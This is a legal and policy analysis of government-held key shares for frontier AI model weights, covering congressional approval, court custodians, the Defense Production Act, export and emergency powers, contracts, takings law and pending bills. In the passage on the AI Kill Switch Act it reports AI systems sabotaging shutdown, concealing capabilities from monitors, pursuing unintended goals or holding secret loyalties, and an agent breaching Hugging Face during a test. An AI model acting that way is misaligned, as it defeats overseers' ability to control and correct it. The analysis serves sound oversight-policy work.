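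Congress can still act by passing laws. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress use this power to approve the government's riskiest AI systems one at a time. Congress would list protected uses, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military operations inside the country. Using AI for any of these would be illegal by default, except for testing and for narrow systems that pose little danger.

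To get permission, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and the people who would operate it. Congress could negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law authorising that system alone. A new congressional office, with separate staff for each party, would provide technical advice. Employees who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, could be prosecuted.

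This avoids the problem in *Chadha* because Congress would be passing actual legislation. Delay would also favour restraint, since the system would stay illegal until both houses agreed. The threat of prosecution would make the company less likely to yield to an official who demanded an unauthorised system, because its own custodians would have a strong reason to refuse.

The proposal does not cover a company's private use of its model, so it would not restrain the company's executives. It would also be far too slow for routine key requests. The institute's article accepts that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, but argues that automating the executive branch without closer congressional oversight would be worse. A president whose party controlled both houses could still get a dangerous system approved, but would have to request the approval publicly.

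### A judge as custodian

Federal judges have the protection that commissioners have lost. They serve for life, Congress cannot cut their pay, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. They already decide urgent, secret requests from the executive branch for search warrants and wiretap orders.

The closest model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to rule on government applications to spy inside the United States. The chief justice chooses its eleven members from sitting federal judges for seven-year terms. They take turns on duty in Washington, where staff lawyers help them examine each application.

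Critics call the court a rubber stamp because it hardly ever rejects surveillance applications. From 1979 to 2012 it received nearly 34,000 and rejected 11, or about one in 3,000. Judges turn down ordinary wiretap applications almost as rarely.

The court's defenders reply that those figures leave out most of its work. Government lawyers usually submit a draft first. If the staff or the judge finds a problem, the lawyers can narrow the request or withdraw it before a formal ruling. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions.

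Later statistics include more of these changes. In 2017 the court handled 1,614 applications and certifications. It granted 1,147 as proposed, modified 391, refused 50 in part and refused 26 outright. By this measure, the court changed or refused at least part of about 29% of the government's requests, though it refused fewer than 2% outright.

A low refusal rate could mean that the government prepares its requests carefully or that the judges defer to it. One well-documented case supports the critics. The court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. The judges had not known about them, because the court normally hears only from the government.

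If a court held a key share, and the executive branch and a company both wanted to open a model, nobody would appear before the judge to argue against it. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to argue the other side. An independent advocate should probably take part in every major decision on key requests, with access to the company's logs and engineers.

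The surveillance court would also need its own engineers, because its staff are mainly lawyers. It would need a separate secure machine for the share, because hackers breached the federal courts' filing system in 2020 and again in 2025. The US Marshals, who guard federal courthouses, are part of the Justice Department, so even the court would rely on the executive branch for physical protection.

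The workload could be manageable if judges handled only unusual requests. If five companies each needed 240 renewals a year, as in the earlier example, they would make 1,200 requests, fewer than the surveillance court received in 2017. If permissions expired daily, a machine would have to grant most renewals under rules the court had approved.

The court itself would have to hold the share. If a judge held it as a member of an executive board, *Slaughter* suggests that the president could remove the judge from the board. Courts might also resist approving weekly software updates, because the Constitution limits them to deciding cases, and approving an update looks much less like a case than issuing a warrant does.

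### Splitting the government's share between branches

The government could split its share by addition, as in the worked example, so that no single branch controlled it. An agency could hold 14 and a court 9, which add up to the government's share of 6 (modulo 17).

The table compares several ways of dividing the share. The company must still supply its own part every time. The figures are based on an illustrative 90% chance that each public office approves a reasonable request within a day, regardless of what the others do.

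| Division of the government's share | Who must join the company to open the weights | Can officials the president can fire supply the share by themselves? | Can those officials block opening? | Chance of approval within a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency holds all of it | The agency | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Court holds all of it | The court | No | No | 90% |
| Agency and court each hold a required piece | Both | No | Yes | 81% |
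| Any two of an agency, a commission and a court | Any two | Yes | Yes | 97% |
| Court plus either the agency or the commission | The court and one other | No | Yes | 89% |
| Agency, court and office of Congress all required | All three | No | Yes | 73% |

The two-out-of-three scheme is the quickest, and it might have been well balanced before *Slaughter*. But the president can now fire the commissioners, and so effectively controls both the agency's piece and the commission's, which are enough without the court's. The last arrangement is the slowest and probably also unlawful, because of *Bowsher*.

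If an agency and a court must both agree to supply the share, a president can't supply it without a judge. But the president could still extract concessions from a company by having the agency refuse or delay. Only giving the court the whole share removes that power. The agency could then give the court evidence and ask it to refuse a request or revoke a permission, much as police ask a judge for a warrant.

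One careless or compliant judge could open the weights for a company. The court could reduce that risk by dividing the share among three judges, chosen by lot and based in different cities, and requiring any two to agree. Under the same 90% assumption, at least two would approve a reasonable request within a day 97% of the time. This matches the fastest scheme in the table without giving the president a piece. The president also couldn't fire custodians outside the federal government, such as a state regulator or Forethought's nine founding states, but Congress could override a state's role and foreign governments would have their own interests.

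Any court-based design would also face pressure for an emergency exception. Surveillance law lets the attorney general start monitoring someone in an emergency and apply to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the monitoring has to stop. The same rule for model weights would let an attorney general and a cooperative company open a model without a judge, and seven days is more than enough time to copy it. An emergency power to shut a model down would be safer, because a judge could reverse the shutdown a few days later.

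## Whether existing US law could compel a company to hand over a share

No known federal statute gives a court or anyone else a key share in a private AI model. Officials who wanted one today would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, in areas such as steel, sanctions, patents and atomic bombs. The easiest way to judge those laws is to ask whether they would authorize this order to an AI company: "Encrypt these weights so that they cannot be loaded or moved without our share."

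An order to hand over a key share would also require the company to build a new key system, destroy its unencrypted copies of the weights, and ask permission to use its own property inside the United States for as long as the model existed. A law that only lets officials obtain things from a company is therefore not enough. The government could not block use of the weights by withholding its share if the company kept a copy of that share, and an arrangement in which officials obtain the whole key is escrow rather than key sharing.

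### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president wide powers over private industry. Hegseth threatened to use it when he met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so no court ruled on the threat. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the threat, sets out the legal arguments, most of which also apply to a key share.

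The president can require that defence work "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Agencies use this power regularly. It would let the government get an AI company's services before other customers, but it would not stop the company from loading its own model.

The act also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of defence contracts. Officials might write a contract for joint custody of the weights and order the company to sign it. But no company is known to sell that service, and Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless Commerce directs otherwise. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the government can use the act to force a company to supply things it doesn't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former military appeals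 judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, disagrees because Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly and did not.

The wording that most helps the government is the power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions" as the president thinks national defence requires. A government lawyer would argue that handing over a key share is one of those conditions. The order could also apply to computers instead of weights, letting the company keep using its data centres only if their machines loaded no frontier model without the government's share.

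The requirement to show scarcity is one obstacle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is "scarce and critical" and that the country cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing appreciable hardship. Advanced chips might pass that test, but weights are hard to call scarce because anyone with the file can copy it for almost nothing.

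The order would also be an unusual use of the allocation power. Presidents used that power to ration copper and aluminium in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic, so that scarce goods went where the country most needed them. Requiring a company to hand over a share would not supply scarce goods to anyone. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quoted an expert who said that nobody had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service. A required share would go further, because it would create a permanent veto over the company's use of its own product.

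Making engineers build the key system raises a separate problem. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in the courts' other powers, to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case a magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the courts that authority. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which explicitly allows compulsion and counts the development of critical technology as a service. Judges might still resist an order to build something that works against the company's own product.

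Another part of the act lets officials demand information. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on training, safety tests and model weights, under an executive order that Trump later rescinded. The provision also allows inspections of records and premises, so a regulator could learn where the weights are and who can load them. A key share is technically information, so an official might try to subpoena one, but the company would keep its own copy and could still use the weights without the official's involvement.

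The Defense Production Act's powers are in force as of early December 2026, but they are due to expire on 11 December. Most of the act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). Another law extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A temporary funding bill then extended it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026), and Trump signed that bill on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

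An act that can lapse is a poor foundation for a key share, which is meant to last for years. The law firm Haynes Boone explained that agencies cannot award new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place orders under some old ones. An order to keep weights locked looks less like an existing contract, so the company could argue that its duty had ended with the act, even though the official still held the share and the machines still needed it.

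A House bill would extend the act to September 2031, but would let a president use the priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. A determined president could soon meet the new condition, because presidents declare national emergencies easily and dozens are in force at any time.

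Four sections of the Defense Production Act never expire. One of them covers the review of foreign investments, the process that produced the golden share in U.S. Steel. If a foreign buyer wanted control of an American AI company, officials could ask for a key share as a condition of approval. They could not use this process to demand one from a company that had no such deal under review.

### Export controls and the missing hook for domestic loading

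The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Commerce cited two authorities for the Fable 5 directive, its power to set "interim controls" on emerging technologies and a regulation that lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a licence.

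This law applies more clearly to weights than to chatbot answers. The directive restricted people who typed a question and received a reply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such a reply is probably not a "release" of technology, because the user never sees the weights, and Commerce wrote in 2016 that merely potential access does not count. But it notes that letting someone handle the weights probably is a release. Copying them to a data centre in another country is an even clearer case.

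The export regulations also cover decryption keys, which they class as "access information". Anyone who needs a licence to give a foreigner some technology also needs one to hand over a key they know will release it.

The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence. It could let a company run a model in Norway only if the machines there needed a government share to load it. It could set the same condition before foreign engineers worked with the weights in California. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, so some companies would find that condition hard to avoid. A company that kept the model in the United States and gave only citizens and permanent residents access to the weights would not need the licence.

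Export control law does not clearly cover loading a model inside the United States. It covers exports, re-exports and "in-country transfer", which means a change of user or use within a foreign country. A government share is supposed to restrain a chief executive who wants to load a model for a private purpose, but if an American executive tells American staff to do this in Virginia, nobody has exported anything.

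Officials could get round the gap by holding up every export licence the company wanted until it agreed to a government-held share that also covered its domestic copies. A court might find that Commerce had used its licensing power for an improper purpose, but the company would have to survive without the licences until the court ruled.

Procedure is another weakness. The four Members of Congress asked Lutnick in their June letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps that they said the act requires before Commerce identifies a model as an emerging technology. If Kessler was right that the order needed no review by other agencies, Commerce could impose a licence condition about key shares without consulting them.

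### What became of the weights rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which created a new export control category for the weights of the most capable private models. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world. The rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations in training and did not cover models whose weights the developer had published.

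The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Just Security more carefully reports an announcement that Commerce "would rescind" it. The difference has had little practical effect, because Commerce told its officers not to enforce the rule, and no known replacement covers weights. If the rule had survived, it would have given officials a regular way to attach custody conditions to weights leaving the country, but it would not have covered loading them within the United States.

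### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 authorizes actions that export law does not. In a declared emergency, a president may "regulate, direct and compel" or "prevent or prohibit" the "holding", "use" or "transfer" of property. Loading weights is a use of property, and an order to encrypt them falls under "direct and compel".

But the act covers only "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The emergency must also concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mostly from abroad. An American executive who plans to misuse an American company's model is not a foreign threat, so a president would have to cite one, such as spies trying to steal the weights.

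That leaves the question of who owns the property. Officials could argue that a foreign shareholder, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, which has a large stake in OpenAI, has an interest in whatever OpenAI owns. The argument is weak because, under ordinary company law, shareholders own shares and not the company's files. But it is not hopeless, because courts have let the Treasury read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases.

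In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the act, and the Court said that they "cannot bear such weight". Much of its reasoning was about taxes, which the Constitution leaves to Congress, and an order to hand over a key share is not a tax. But the Court also described the act's nine verbs as ways to sanction foreigners or to control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and a US company is not engaged in foreign commerce when it runs its own model in its own building.

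Three of the six justices also relied on the *major questions doctrine*, which requires Congress to speak clearly if it means to give away a power of great economic or political importance. They saw no exception for emergency laws, and they counted it against the government that no president had used the act for tariffs in half a century. The other three reached the same result by reading the act in the ordinary way, so the doctrine did not have a majority in this case.

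Winning such a case can take a long time. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled, about a year after the first tariffs. An AI company could likewise spend a year under an order before the courts finally found it unlawful.

### Secrecy laws

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order that an invention "be kept secret" if publishing it would harm national security. Around 6,000 of these orders are in force, some on inventions the government did not fund. In 1978 the NSA had the Patent Office impose two on private encryption devices, and lifted both within months after the inventors protested publicly.

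The Invention Secrecy Act applies only when someone files for a patent. AI companies keep their weights as trade secrets and have no reason to file them with the Patent Office. Even if a secrecy order were issued, it would forbid only disclosure of the invention, so a company could comply and still use the model every day.

*Classification* is even less useful against an unwilling company. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, officials can classify something only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. A private company's weights meet none of those conditions. A government lawyer might argue that holding a key share would put the weights under government control, but the government would first have to hold a share. A president could rewrite the order without Congress, but the new version would still mainly bind officials and contractors,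 who agree to secrecy rules in return for access.

The Atomic Energy Act is the exception, because it can make private work secret as soon as it is done. It covers "all data concerning" the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", whoever produced it. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

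If a model could design a nuclear weapon, officials might argue that its weights contained weapon design data. They would struggle to identify which weights held the design, and the same weights would also be used for unrelated tasks. If they won, they would get far more than a key share, because only people with the right clearance could lawfully access the data. That would probably end the model as a public product.

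An episode from around 1970 suggests that a negotiated agreement is more likely than compulsion. KMS Industries, a private company in Michigan, wanted to develop laser fusion power, and the Atomic Energy Commission said the work fell under its secrecy rules. After long negotiations, the company went ahead with its own money under a contract that accepted the commission's rules. The commission's strong legal claim mattered mostly because it got the company to negotiate.

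### What a president can do without Congress

If no statute fits, a president might claim the power as commander-in-chief. Truman tried this on 8 April 1952, when he ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills just before a strike. He feared the strike would cut off supplies for the Korean War. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no such power.

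Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that a president has the most power when acting with Congress's approval and the least when acting against its wishes. When Congress has been silent, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances. Truman was in the weakest position, because five years earlier Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

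In 1952, the Defense Production Act let a president requisition property for national defence, subject to conditions that Truman's lawyers admitted he had not met. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. It would have been the most natural basis for demanding control of a company's master key.

A president who ordered a company to hand over a share today would argue, correctly, that Congress has never rejected the idea. The company would answer that Congress has passed several related laws and limited each one. Export law covers only what crosses the border, and the emergency powers act covers only property with a foreign interest. The company has the better argument, particularly since *Youngstown* also concerned private industry at home during a war.

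The government's best reply would be to cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let a president suspend Americans' claims against Iran although no statute specifically authorized it. Congress had long accepted similar settlements with foreign countries, but it has no comparable history of letting presidents hold keys to a domestic company's product.

### Shares granted by contract

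A company could agree to hand over a key share even if officials had no power to order it to. The Defense Department could make a share a condition of a large contract. The NSA could offer to help defend a company's data centres against foreign spies in exchange for one. An agency might also require a share before letting a company use classified data or test its model on secret problems.

Unlike an ordinary purchase, a contract for a key share has to cover the copies of the model that executives use as well as those the company runs for the military. It must also require the company to destroy its spare keys and unencrypted weights, and allow inspections. The False Claims Act gives these terms some force, because a company that falsely certified that it had complied in order to get paid could owe three times the government's losses.

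The contract also needs terms for when it ends. Each side can usually walk away when an agency stops buying software, but a model that needs the agency's share will still need it after the contract expires. The company would therefore want the contract to require the agency to surrender its share, or to have a neutral third party hold a sealed copy. But an easy exit would defeat the purpose, because executives planning to misuse the model could give notice first. A notice period of a year or more would at least warn people.

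Contracts have one advantage over all the statutes above, because they can name a custodian who doesn't answer to the president, such as a university or a private trustee. The statutes give power to the president or to departments that answer to the president, so a share handed over under them would go to the kind of custodian least able to refuse a president. But the agency and the company could later agree to change the contract, so it offers little protection if officials and executives are working together.

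Consent is voluntary when a company that refuses loses only what the deal offered. Anthropic has a real choice if turning down a contract just means that the Defense Department buys from a competitor, but much less of one if refusing also threatens its business with other customers. The law firm Jones Walker described the February demand as a "72-hour ultimatum" that was backed by a threat of compulsion and ended in a procurement blacklist.

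The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *United States v. Tingey* (1831). The Navy Department had allegedly made an officer sign a financial guarantee to keep his job, on terms that went beyond the law. The Court held that the government may make voluntary contracts without a specific statute, but that officials may not use their position to extract terms the law does not require. An AI company could cite the case if officials demanded a share before lifting an order unrelated to custody of the weights.

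A company would find it difficult to prove coercion. Federal courts ask whether the company accepted the terms against its will, whether it had no real alternative, and whether the government's wrongful pressure put it in that position. A threat to use a lawful power usually does not count as wrongful. Since nobody knows exactly what the Defense Production Act allows, a company can't easily tell whether a threat to use it is lawful. Baker, the former judge, observed that a "potential authority" sometimes gives the government enough leverage.

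The events of June 2026 fall between free consent and coercion. In his letter easing the controls on Mythos 5, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", Axios reported. Anthropic made that commitment while its best models were offline. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but said it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", according to the law firm Steptoe. If officials had asked either company for a key share that month, its agreement would have been weak evidence that it was willing.

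### How far each authority reaches

The ranking below is a judgement based on how much of the order each authority would cover and how likely a court would be to accept it. The second and third places are close.

| Authority | Loading inside the United States | Moving weights abroad | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract | Yes, if the company agrees | Yes, if the company agrees | The company can refuse |
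| 2. Defense Production Act, allocation | Arguably | Arguably | Almost untested; expires on 11 December unless Congress acts |
| 3. Export Control Reform Act | No | Yes, through licence conditions | The border, except for foreign staff |
| 4. Emergency economic powers | Only with a foreign interest in the weights | Probably | Needs a mostly foreign threat |
| 5. Atomic Energy Act | Only if the weights hold nuclear weapons data | The same | Says nothing about other dangers |
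| 6. Defense Production Act, information | No, but can reveal it | No, but can reveal it | Gives officials knowledge without a veto |
| 7. President acting alone | Probably not | Probably not | *Youngstown* |
| 8. Invention Secrecy Act | No | Can bar disclosure | Needs a patent application |
| 9. Classification | No | No | Does not cover purely private information |

Lawyers disagree most about the second and third rows. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Defense Production Act applies to AI, said neither side had "a slam dunk" in the dispute over Claude's contract terms. Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation wording arguably favoured the government in that dispute, but that a demand to retrain Claude would be harder to defend because it looked more like a demand for a new product. An order to hand over a key share falls somewhere between those two demands. The government could argue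 that encryption leaves the model unchanged, while the company could answer that a model it needs permission to run is not the one it built its business on. The company's argument seems stronger, since the order would also require its engineers to build something new.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the case that export-control law has always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly what the law is for. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June order an unprecedented use of the law because it covered the mere use of a model. This disagreement matters less for a key share, because both sides can accept that weights are technology, and loading a model in Virginia is not an export under either view.

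Bullock expected that a company facing a formal Defense Production Act order would comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Complying first would be riskier with a key share than with most orders. Once the company had encrypted the weights and destroyed its other copies, it could not decrypt them until the official supplied the share, even if it won in court.

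## What a new statute would have to say, and its constitutional limits

Congress could settle most of these disputes with a law on key shares, but no known bill does so. The closest is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. It doesn't mention encryption keys, but a key-share law would have to settle the same points its sponsors did: which models to cover, when officials may act and how a company can object.

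### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The bill would cover companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the model costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to cut off users, stop the model from answering and shut it down.

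The department could order a shutdown only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
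- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

All four concern an AI system acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it. A chief executive's use of an obedient model to seize power would probably not be a covered incident, because the model would be doing what its operator intended. A model with a secret loyalty might qualify if it hid that loyalty from monitors. The bill also excludes models that the company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach itself began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

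After an incident, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then order a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify its compliance.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The department would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would be treated as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The same court left the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic in force for more than six months before ruling on it.

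After a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company whose model earned $30 million a day could pay the larger fine and still make money, and a person about to take over the government would have little reason to fear it. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order.

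At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### An order and a withheld share

To stop a model under the Kill Switch Act, officials have to make a finding and send an order, and the company's staff have to obey it. If officials hold a required key share, a stored model can't be loaded until they supply their share, so they can keep it locked without making a finding or relying on staff to obey an order.

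The regulator's key share therefore protects much better than an order against an executive who would ignore the order, but an order protects better against an abusive official because it gives the company a decision to challenge.

A court can undo a shutdown order more easily than it can make an official supply a withheld key share. If the court strikes down the order, the company can restart its model the same day. If an official is withholding a share, the court has to compel the official to provide it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act, lets courts compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. A statute directing an agency to use its share "in the interest of national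 security" would not require any specific action.

It is also hard to prove that an agency's delay is unlawful. The D.C. Circuit uses a loose six-part test that includes whether Congress set a timetable and what else the agency has to do. Courts applying it have sometimes accepted delays of years.

An official who withholds a share might also cite *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), but the comparison is weak. The Supreme Court held in that case that courts usually can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Such a decision leaves people alone. Withholding a share stops a company from using its property, so it is more like refusing a licence, which courts do review. But it would be hard to get a refusal reviewed if the official never answered.

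Expiring permissions could also conflict with the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a company that applies on time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keep the old licence until the agency decides. If that rule covered a key share, a company with a pending renewal would still have the legal right to run its model, but its machines would erase the key on schedule.

### How a statute could make refusals reviewable

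Congress could require the custodian to approve or refuse every request within 72 hours. This would create the specific duty that *Norton* requires and limit what an official could extract by stalling. In the earlier example of a model that would earn $20 million a day, three days of silence would cost the company $60 million, or $200 million if a court then took another week to rule.

The custodian should also have to give written reasons. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't substitute new ones later. If the custodian must name a permitted ground and the facts behind it, a judge can check both.

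The statute also has to say what happens if an official misses the deadline. It could follow the Kill Switch Act and treat silence as a refusal, which lets the company go straight to court but leaves the model locked. Treating silence as consent would protect the company better, but a court would then have to hold a sealed copy of the government's share and be required to use it if no reasoned refusal had arrived by the deadline.

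Consent by default would let a company get approval by jamming the official's machine for 72 hours or bribing the official to do nothing. Congress could reduce this danger by letting silence approve only renewals for the same model on the same machines. For a new model or a new site, silence would count as a refusal that the company could appeal. A stalling official could then slow the company's growth but not threaten its existing business.

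If a court held the whole share, as in the design described earlier, officials would again have to justify stopping the company, which would restore much of the benefit of an order.

### Which other laws come close to custody

Two other relevant bills are before Congress. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to government custody of weights. If the Energy Department asked, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to give it materials for testing, which could include the source code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

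A department with a readable copy of the weights and enough chips could run the model by itself, as it could under an escrow arrangement. The bill would do little to restrain executives, because it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company. No known action has followed its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced as H.R. 9925 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release, but it gives the government no weights or keys. Before suspending either, the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from particular causes,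 such as help with making weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The secretary could limit a model's use to particular people or purposes, which a key share can't do. A provisional order could last 45 days. The company could request a hearing inside the department, which would have 30 days from the request to decide. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. A ban as short as the 18-day one on Fable 5 could therefore end before a court could hear any other challenge to it. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

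A key-share law should borrow a clause from the FRONTIER Act but broaden it. The Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over restrictions imposed in any other way. Officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as espionage, so the key-share version should cover any federal attempt to influence a pending key request.

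Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had stronger powers to enforce the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. Under the Act's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can use these powers when written information is insufficient or when its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Each request must give a reason and a deadline. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

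The draft procedural rules went further than the article's wording. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, they said the Commission could demand the weights, the machines that host the model, and access to "inspect and modify". Such access could become custody if officials kept a copy of the weights, but they would not hold a required key share, because the company could still load the model without them.

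| Law or bill | What officials get | Does it restrain private use by company leaders? | How close is it to custody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to order a shutdown after an incident | Only for models the company also sells, and probably not if the model is obedient | Not close |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to suspend a model in an emergency | Yes, if the danger meets the definition | Not close, but covers internal use |
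| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The weights, on request | No | Very close to escrow |
| EU AI Act | Access for evaluation, and control over sales in Europe | Hardly | Close if officials can keep the weights |

### Would the government have to pay for its share?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". A company that won a takings claim would usually get money rather than an end to the scheme, but if its model were worth billions of dollars, the government might drop the scheme to avoid paying. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that developers' existing investments might entitle them to compensation if the government restricted a model's release.

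The Supreme Court applied the Takings Clause to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its safety data. The Court held that the data was property, and that the agency might owe compensation for disclosing data it had received while the law guaranteed secrecy. The agency owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the terms, because the company knew the new terms and chose to apply anyway.

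Weights are trade secrets too, but a regulator can't learn anything about them from a single key share. The Senate bill's requirement to hand over the weights themselves is much easier to challenge in court. Under *Monsanto*, a key-share law would also probably be safest if it covered only models trained after it passes, because companies would know the terms before investing. But such a law would not stop executives from misusing existing models.

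*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) is more helpful to companies. Under a programme to support prices, raisin growers had to hand over part of their crop, as much as 47% in one year. The government argued that this was a condition of selling raisins, much as handing over safety data was a condition of selling pesticides. The Court disagreed and found a taking. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous.

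Given the hacking abilities that models showed in 2026, the government could plausibly argue that a frontier model is more like a pesticide. But a company that uses its own model only internally has a good answer, because Monsanto gave up data in exchange for permission to sell a product, and this company isn't asking to sell anything.

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking because it deprived the owners of their right to keep people out. An AI company could argue that a law requiring it to give a regulator a key share likewise deprives it of control over its property.

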